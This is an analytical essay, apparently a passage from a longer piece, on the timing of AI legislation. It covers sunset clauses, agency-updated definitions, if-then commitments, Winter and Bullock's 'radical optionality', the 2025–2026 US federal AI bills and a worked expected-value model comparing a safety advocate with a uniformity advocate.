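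*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* gives a reason to worry about the bottom row. In its model, renewal depends on the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary law lapsed, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy, rather than on the temporary policy itself. If a powerful committee chair is content to have no audit rule, the rule could lapse even if it has worked.

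When a law has an expiry date, drafters can make its expiry unattractive to the people who would otherwise let it lapse. For example, a federal act could require audits and displace state AI laws, with both provisions expiring after three years. AI companies might dislike the audits, but they would also dislike the return of the state laws, so they would have a reason to negotiate a renewal.

Legislators may also learn less from sunset clauses than supporters hope. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that the clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, is more favorable, but only if legislators are willing to let the law expire and renew it by active choice instead of habit. In the US states he studied, expiry dates on agencies brought the most consistent gains, while those on individual rules helped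 only when legislators carried out real oversight and the rule would lapse without a vote.

An expiry date also gives legislators power over the agency that enforces the rule. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* presents sunset reviews as a bargaining tool legislatures can use to limit the executive's influence. An agency that will soon need votes to survive might hesitate to fail a company in an audit if important legislators want to protect that company.

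How long a law lasts before it expires should depend on when the organization expects the danger. A law that lapses in 2029 does little for an organization mainly worried about 2031, unless the law's supporters are confident it will be renewed.

### Definitions that an agency can update

A legislature can also write a broad rule and let an agency fill in the details most likely to go out of date. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) treats a rule's precision as a measure of its flexibility and finds that more precise rules make waiting more valuable. A legislature that expects its window to close soon therefore has a reason to pass a looser rule.

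In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) use California's vetoed SB 1047 as an example of the danger of precise legal definitions. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill. Earlier drafts had let an agency update the definition, but legislators probably added the fixed cost to reassure startups that the law would never apply to them.

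The example is slightly weaker than Winter and Bullock suggest. The $6 million excludes anything DeepSeek spent before the final run, and the bill would still have covered the most expensive models from the leading American laboratories. But the threshold would have missed cheaper competitors, which matters more as those competitors improve.

An agency can update a threshold more easily than it can change what a law regulates. The EU's AI Act lets the European AI Office decide largely for itself which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, but the office can't make the act regulate companies instead of models. Because the act regulates models, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies one has made a new model with its own legal duties. In an interview that Wiblin describes, the policy analyst Dean Ball warned that early laws could lock in this kind of mistake by using computing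 thresholds to regulate models instead of companies.

Delegating more would avoid some of these problems but would also give an agency more power over questions that many people think elected legislators should settle. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that the Supreme Court has recently limited what Congress can delegate. They would restrict the scope of each delegation and keep the agency answerable to Congress and the White House.

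An agency can also weaken a definition. A reader of AI Frontiers, an online publication about AI, wrote that under a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If the same is true of the agency that defines "frontier model", the definition could change after every election, and the organization would have replaced the risk of an outdated rule with the risk of a hostile regulator.

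### Rules that wait for evidence

In an if-then commitment, a legislature passes a rule now that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. An audit requirement, for example, might begin once any model can carry out a specified kind of cyberattack in an approved test. Opponents who doubt the condition will ever be met have less reason to fight the bill, and if it is met, supporters don't need another window to pass the rule.

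Suppose the condition has an 80% chance of being met if audits would help and a 20% chance if they wouldn't. Acting now is then worth 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 24, or about 51 points, and the break-even closing probability falls to 27%. If those chances were 50% and 10% instead, acting now would be worth only about 33 points. The permanent rule would then be better, because the conditional one would too often fail to take effect when audits would help.

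The condition therefore has to detect danger reliably, and early enough to prepare for it. If it takes a year to train auditors, the requirement should begin when models show a warning sign that usually comes a year before the dangerous capability. Someone other than the developer should run the test, since a company that tests its own models could avoid the requirement by testing less thoroughly.

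Some harms may never produce a clear signal. Another AI Frontiers reader gave the example of software that ranks a job applicant 47th instead of 12th, or adds 0.4% to the price of a loan. Nobody sues over one such decision, and no single test would show that millions of them add up to a serious problem.

Legislators can also postpone a rule just before it would apply, as the EU did with its high-risk AI duties. A rule triggered by evidence would be open to the same pressure for delay, and the companies it was about to affect would have the strongest reason to lobby.

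Winter and Bullock mention another approach, in which the law requires companies to reduce risks but lets them decide how. Lawmakers then don't have to predict the right safety measures or the right trigger. But a careless company could comply by writing a weak plan unless a regulator can reject it.

### Drafts and allies for the next window

An organization that decides to wait can use the year to prepare, so that its campaign takes less time once it starts. In the state example from earlier, starting a six-month campaign a year late cut its chance of finishing in time from 82% to 48%, which is a closing probability of 42%. Suppose the organization spends that year writing the bill, having lawyers check it, and recruiting sponsors, so that passing it takes only three months. The delayed campaign finishes in month 15, when the window has roughly a 55% chance of being open. The closing probability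 falls to about a third, slightly below the break-even value of 34%, which makes waiting marginally better.

Preparation can also help after a window has closed. If an organization has a draft and a list of supporters, its second chance is more like that of a campaign that has already reached a vote.

Some people prepare for policies that look unlikely today. Lawfare describes *AI 2040*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, as a policy roadmap for delaying superintelligence. Winter and Bullock see no realistic chance that the United States or Europe will soon adopt a treaty banning frontier AI development. If a disaster changed that, legislators might have only weeks to choose a plan, and they would probably start with one that already existed.

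Draft bills lose value over time. Thresholds go out of date, sponsors leave office, and allies move to other issues. An accident may also create demand for a different measure than the one drafted. After OpenAI's cyber incident in July 2026, two House members wanted a power to shut down dangerous models, so a group with an audit bill would have had to show them that audits could have prevented the incident. Several short drafts for different kinds of accident may therefore be more useful than one long bill.

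### The case for radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, apply this reasoning to government as a whole. Their strategy, which they call radical optionality, is to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the staff, information and legal powers that a government would need to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock base it on four assumptions:

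1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what their benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with major military as well as civilian uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity to provide that oversight will take years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

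Winter and Bullock address their argument partly to people who would leave AI to the market. They agree that excessive regulation of nuclear power did great damage, but point out that almost nobody would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to national security, governments will regulate it, and an unprepared government is more likely to do so harshly or badly.

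They also disagree with people who want strict rules immediately. Governments have often misjudged where a technology was going. Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the spread of personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. In the interview *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed another risk of the precautionary approach in Europe, that governments adopt rules they lack the expertise to enforce.

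The fourth assumption makes preparation urgent. Winter and Bullock argue that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share the results, and design lawful powers, so the window for a proportionate response would probably have closed by the time the risks were unmistakable. But Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and published tests of several models the following May, so a government with money and freedom to hire can build a testing team in months. A national system of auditors, backed by legal powers, would probably take longer.

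The table summarizes their proposals.

| Area | Proposal | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | Companies publish what they can safely disclose and send sensitive details to a federal office, with independent audits to follow | Washington abandoned a proposed federal reporting rule |
| Whistleblowers | Federal law protects employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law | California's SB 53 covers only some employees |
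| Sharing information | Agencies, allied governments and laboratories set up secure channels, and companies can share safety information without breaching antitrust law | Governments can't create such channels quickly in an emergency |
| Flexible rules | Legislatures use if-then commitments and let agencies update definitions | Fixed definitions go out of date |
| Evaluations | Congress gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a legal basis and more money, and governments support independent testers | Bills to create a federal testing system have stalled |
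| Security | Government writes detailed voluntary standards and makes them a condition of grants and contracts | A government can't control a model that someone has stolen |
| Hiring | Agencies pay more, hire faster and keep a reserve corps of outside experts | Britain's institute has about ten times CAISI's funding |
| State laws | Congress waits to displace state laws until it has chosen a federal approach | A 2025 proposal would have blocked most state AI laws without replacing them |

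The advice on state laws follows from the difficulty of reversing a mistake. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so if it displaced state AI laws without replacing them, it probably wouldn't repeal that decision or pass a substantial federal law soon afterward. Leaving the states free to legislate keeps more options open, because Congress can still override burdensome state laws once it knows which ones they are.

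Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because they want governments to devote "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to it. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of some benefit during the most important invention in human history would justify those resources a thousand times over.

Whether a measure is worth its cost depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose a good transition to transformative AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, about a year of world output. A measure with a 5% chance of improving the odds by a tenth of a percentage point is then worth $5 billion, so it would be well worth buying at $100 million but not at $10 billion. Someone who thinks human survival is at stake will use a much larger figure than $100 trillion, but still has to ask whether a different measure would do more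 with the same money. Political capital is even scarcer than money, and legislators who use it on hiring reform may not have enough left for an audit law.

### Objections to preparing first

A government might build all this capacity and never need it. Winter and Bullock accept that if AI progress stalls, most of their policies will turn out to have been redundant. Unused capacity can still have been worth building if it didn't take too many resources. Suppose that trained auditors would raise the chance that the audit rule is good from 70% to 80%, which would raise the value of the permanent rule from 46 points to 64. If there is only a 30% chance that anyone will ever adopt the rule, training the auditors is worth up to about 5 points, which could easily justify a modest program but not an unlimited one.

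Providing information also burdens companies. Winter and Bullock say that the abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. AI companies that commented on the proposal suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea. But sending an email is the smallest part of the work, and a company that doesn't already test its models would first have to start. Winter and Bullock concede that disclosure can expose trade secrets, that audits are a heavier burden, and that onerous reporting could harm innovation. They rely on careful design and oversight to limit these problems. Their institute is more cautious in its announcement than they are in parts of the essay, and states plainly that some safety measures do burden innovation.

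A more political worry is that the strategy suits companies that want to delay regulation, since they can support better hiring and more testing every year while opposing any rule that would restrict them. Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future* (2026), a podcast interview with Bullock, has a segment on industry convenience. In the essay, Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should support these measures anyway, because the measures are realistic now and don't prevent anyone from campaigning for more. Bullock (2026) adds that even someone who favors strict regulation should prefer the strategy to the status quo. He expects companies to benefit too, since a sudden public demand for regulation would harm them less if the government could respond competently.

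The reply works for a large movement that can run several campaigns at once, but less well for an organization that can run only one, because supporting the modest measure may mean giving up the ambitious one. Broad agreement also doesn't guarantee that even modest measures will pass. Winter and Bullock themselves observe that almost nobody publicly opposes more testing, yet when a bipartisan Senate bill proposed to require it, people treated the bill as a gesture with no serious chance of passing.

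Political will could also fade before a government uses what it has built. Winter and Bullock expect a strong response to be "politically inevitable" if transformative AI is close and serious dangers are appearing. But preparation can easily disappear, as the history of their own proposals shows. The federal reporting rule depended on an executive order by President Biden, and the government dropped it after President Trump revoked the order. Capacity that Congress establishes by law and funds for several years would be harder to remove, although its staff could still leave.

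Some critics fear the opposite, that a government with new powers will use them too soon or against its opponents. Bullock says he can't promise this won't happen. He and Winter think the government abused emergency powers in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. A government might need the same powers in a real emergency, but because they can be abused, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They favor measures, such as better testing, that help a government protect people without making it much easier to threaten them. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

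Leaving out emergency powers makes the strategy safer but also slower. If an agency discovers that a model is dangerous but has no authority to stop its release, it has to ask Congress for a new law, and the lead time starts again. A narrow power to delay a release, granted in advance and triggered by evidence specified in the law, would avoid part of that delay, but it would also bring back part of the risk of abuse.

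The least developed part of the strategy is how to decide when preparation should end. Winter and Bullock say that stronger regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing, but they don't say which test result or incident would show this. Bullock accepts that people may disagree about when that moment has come, and a reader of AI Frontiers called deciding when to exercise the option the harder problem. After the July 2026 incident, one official could have argued that the moment had arrived and another that the incident was only a reason to hire more testers. A government that adopts the strategy should settle in advance what evidence would be enough and who would judge it, because people who benefit from delay can always ask for another year of preparation.

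## A worked decision: an imperfect federal AI bill now or a later one

Since 2025, people on both sides of the American debate over AI law have had to decide whether to accept an imperfect federal bill or hold out for a better one. Some want binding safety rules for the most powerful models, while others mainly want light rules that are the same in every state. They often negotiate over the same bills, but a delay that helps one side can hurt the other.

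### From the Senate vote to the first bipartisan draft

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump tried to limit those laws without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. The order told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. According to the National Law Review, the task force existed by May 2026, but the Commerce Department still hadn't finished its list of "onerous" laws, which the order had required within 90 days.

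Pressure on individual states did more. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that an AI safety bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican, was "unfixable." Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator. In Colorado, the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the state's AI law, and the state replaced it before any court had ruled.

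In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a four-page framework. Early in June, Trump signed an order suggesting that AI companies give the government their newest models for a 30-day review before release. Two days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers of the most capable models to disclose information about them and obtain outside audits, and it would have overridden state laws on model development for three years.

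The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. Semafor reported that many Democrats would rather wait until after the November elections, when they could claim more of the credit for a law. Senator Maria Cantwell replied "It's June" when asked whether Congress could pass something in 2026.

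### From the July bill to the December session

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The bill would block new state duties on AI developers only in the areas it covered itself: risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

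That change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June draft, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Others were only partly satisfied. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the limits on states and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

In mid-September, after a series of warnings from AI companies, members of Congress tried to act in the few days before they left to campaign. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill. House leaders disagreed about whether Congress should act. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for immediate legislation, while Speaker Mike Johnson told McDaniel and other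 reporters that companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to. Congress left without passing a safety law.

Democrats then won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They still can't legislate alone, because a Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate, which means winning over four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they need two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," Trump said after the election, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026).

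On 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader for a "day-one plan" on AI. He called the time before the next presidential election a "two-year audition" for his party. The same day, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In early December, lawmakers still hadn't agreed whether a federal law should displace state laws, the Associated Press reported.

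### How the forecasts have fared

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold in September that passing an AI bill would certainly be impossible before the midterms, and probably also in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He had a reason to say so, because he was presenting his own narrower bill, which would make companies keep a "kill switch" for their models, as the only one that could pass in the near term.

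Kennedy was right about the months before the election and, so far, about safety legislation in the lame-duck session, which isn't over. But Congress has passed or advanced other measures that affect AI. On 3 December Trump signed a law that speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, reports that the law also requires new data centers to pay for any extra electricity demand or build their own supply. The same day, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

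Whether these measures count against Kennedy depends on what he meant by an AI bill. Both had an easier path through Congress than a safety law, because Trump supported the permitting deal and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. Forecasts that a bill will fail are usually right, so Kennedy's success is only weak evidence that he can predict what the next Congress will do.

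Some outcomes were better than some observers had expected. Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026), dated 2 December, called the permitting bill's final passage uncertain, and Trump signed the bill the next day. The push for chip controls recovered more slowly. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had lobbied a similar proposal out of the defense bill. Its supporters got a second chance within a year, largely because of a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive that they could not have planned for.

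The permitting bill also shows what waiting can gain and put at risk. Holland & Knight write that the election gave Democrats a stronger bargaining position, which they used to push for more protection of tribal interests and historic sites. But Senate support for the package fell, with 70 senators voting to advance it and 62 voting for final passage.

### Preemption as a closing window

People who want uniform rules have good reason to think delay hurts them. At a panel in May 2026, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, said that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," because state laws differ (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). As states pass more laws, Congress has more existing law to override.

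The proposals since 2025 fit his forecast.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ban that the Senate removed from the budget bill | Blocks most of them for ten years |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Displaces laws on model development for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bars new duties on developers in three areas |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Displaces only laws weaker than the federal rules |

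Each proposal would have displaced less state law than the one before. The growing number of state laws only partly explains this. Obernolte and Trahan made the July change while Republicans still controlled Congress, after opposition that included a letter from 203 state lawmakers. Trahan made the November change about two weeks after her party's victory. The elections may also speed up state lawmaking, since Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more states, as Lau and colleagues report.

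The same delay brought better terms for people who want binding rules. By November, a Democrat who had rejected the June draft could hope to vote for a version that left stricter state laws in force. When reporters asked Ted Lieu, a House Democratic leader, whether 2027 might be too late, he said states would have to act in the meantime. Relying on states is less secure than it sounds, because the White House helped stop Utah's bill without any federal law.

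A later bill with better terms might also fail to pass. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door forums on AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and personal data then failed despite support from both parties. They partly blame the closed forums, which they say kept the public from seeing why the bills were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. On either account, a Senate majority and a lot of attention weren't enough to pass the bills.

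### The same offer to two people

Suppose that in January 2027, congressional leaders propose a compromise modeled on the July bill. It would require outside audits and incident reports, and permanently bar states from making their own rules for developers on those subjects. The president supports it, but it will pass only if two people, who each speak for a large bloc of votes, also back it.

The safety advocate wants a stricter law that leaves stronger state rules in place, while the uniformity advocate wants a lighter law that overrides more of them. Each can back the compromise now or hold out for a year.

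The numbers below are illustrative and don't estimate the merits of any real bill. Each person's points measure only what that person wants, with their ideal law worth 100. The two people agree on almost everything, to make the comparison easier to follow.

| Input | Safety advocate | Uniformity advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law works as hoped (p) | 70% | 70% |
| Value of the compromise if it works (B) | 60 | 60 |
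| Loss if it doesn't (L) | 40 | 40 |
| Value of the later law if it works, after a year's delay (B₂) | 80 | 80 |
| Chance that the year exposes a bad law (r) | 50% | 50% |
| Closing probability (q) | 60% | 60% |
| Residual share (k) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chance that the compromise uses up demand for a stronger law (u) | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that Congress strengthens it if demand survives (a) | 40% | 40% |
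| Effect of strengthening it (G) | +30 | −30 |

The two advocates judge whether the law works by different standards. The safety advocate would consider the compromise a failure if auditors missed the real dangers while states couldn't step in, whereas the uniformity advocate would consider it one if audits turned out to be expensive and courts let most state laws stand anyway.

The window closes for each advocate if the law they are holding out for no longer has a realistic chance by January 2028. Divided government makes that likely in both cases, because the president can veto a stricter law and the Democratic majorities can refuse to pass a lighter one. If the window closes, the safety advocate can probably still get something close to the compromise, but the uniformity advocate expects more state laws in force and a Congress with little interest in overriding them.

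Backing the compromise now is worth

pB − (1 − p)L + (1 − u)aG.

The first two terms total 30 points for each advocate. The last term, the chance that the compromise becomes a base for amendment, adds 6 points for the safety advocate and subtracts 6 for the uniformity advocate, bringing their totals to 36 and 24.

Waiting is worth

(1 − q + qk) × [pB₂ − (1 − r)(1 − p)L].

The bracket comes to 50 points for both advocates. Multiplying it by the chance of getting the later law, then adding whatever survives if the window closes, gives the value of waiting, which is 38 points for the safety advocate and 20 for the uniformity advocate. Although they made the same forecast about the window, the safety advocate holds out, by a margin of 2 points, and the uniformity advocate backs the bill, by a margin of 4.

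If a weak law uses up the demand for a strong one, the safety advocate could lose a lot. The formula doesn't subtract that loss separately because the value of waiting already includes the chance of a stronger law, and subtracting the loss would count it twice. For the uniformity advocate, using up that demand is one of the attractions of the compromise.

Both possibilities have some support. The National Law Review describes a House package that collects more than 20 earlier proposals as a possible foundation for fuller legislation later. But interest in a subject often fades after a vote, and Colorado's experience shows that amendments can weaken a law. If the law were as likely to be weakened as strengthened, and by as much, the compromise would be worth 30 points to both, and neither decision would change.

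### Which disagreements matter

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Input | Range tried | Safety advocate backs the compromise if it is | Uniformity advocate backs the compromise if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law works | 50% to 90% | Above 78% | Above 63% |
| Value of the compromise | 50 to 70 | Above 63 | Above 54 |
| Loss from a law that fails | 20 to 60 | Below 29 | Below 57 |
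| Value of the later law | 70 to 90 | Below 76 | Anywhere in the range |
| Chance that the year exposes a bad law | 0% to 100% | Below 28% | Anywhere in the range |
| Closing probability | 40% to 80% | Above 70% | Above 52% |
| Residual share | 0.2 either side of the starting value | Below 0.53 | Below 0.13 |
| Chance that demand is used up | 20% to 80% | Below 33% | Anywhere in the range |
| Chance that Congress strengthens the law | 20% to 60% | Above 53% | Anywhere in the range |

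(The residual share can be negative if the alternative to the compromise is something worse than no federal law. For the uniformity advocate, that might be a strict federal law under a later president.)

The two options are so nearly equal that any of the nine inputs can reverse the safety advocate's decision, but for the same reason a small error would do this person little harm. Larger losses would come from misjudging how good the compromise is or what would survive if the window closed. If the compromise is worth 50 points instead of 60, holding out is better by 9 points, and if it is worth 70, backing it is better by 5. Whether weak laws use up demand matters less, changing the value of the compromise by only about 7 points over the whole range in the table.

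For the uniformity advocate, four of the nine inputs make no difference within these ranges, including both assumptions about later amendments. The advocate should focus on whether the bill will produce uniform rules and what the next Congress would accept. Someone who shares Londono's view that the veto creates an opening for light regulation might put the probability that the window closes at 40%. Waiting would then be worth 30 points, compared with 24 for acting now, so that person should wait.

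The two could also spend months arguing over whether the closing probability is 55% or 65% without changing either decision, because anywhere between 52% and 70%, one should back the bill and the other should hold out. Below 52% both should hold out, and above 70% both should back it.

Changing one input at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. If the safety advocate raised either the chance that the law works to 75% or the chance that the window closes to 65%, that change alone would still leave waiting as the better choice. Making both changes would put backing the compromise slightly ahead, at 41 points to 40.7.

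Some inputs would also change together in practice. A serious AI accident in 2027 might make a strict law easier to pass and a light one harder. If it lowered the closing probability to 40% for the safety advocate and raised it to 80% for the uniformity advocate, waiting would be worth 42 points to the safety advocate and 10 to the uniformity advocate. Expecting such an accident would therefore increase their disagreement about waiting.

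### Changing the bill instead of the forecast

With the starting numbers, the compromise fails because the safety advocate won't back it. Its sponsors could try to change that person's forecast or change the text. Suppose the bar on state rules expires after three years, and this cuts the safety advocate's loss under a bad compromise from 40 points to 25. The compromise is then worth 40.5 points to that person, more than the 38 from waiting. If the expiry date also makes a working compromise worth 55 points to the uniformity advocate instead of 60, the compromise overall is still worth 20.5 to that person, just above the 20 from waiting, so both advocates would back it.

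That agreement is fragile. If the expiry date lowered the bill's value to the uniformity advocate by 6 points instead of 5, that person would prefer to wait. The safety advocate may also doubt that three years is short enough. At the December panel that Keith covered, Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI." A safety advocate who agrees might expect the loss to fall only to 35, which would make the compromise worth 37.5 points, less than waiting.

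Sponsors could instead let stronger state laws stand, as Trahan proposed in November. If that also cut the safety advocate's loss to 25, the safety advocate would support the bill. But companies would still face different rules in the strictest states, so the uniformity advocate might value a working compromise at 50 instead of 60. Backing the bill would then be worth 17 points to the uniformity advocate, less than waiting. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't signed on to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him.
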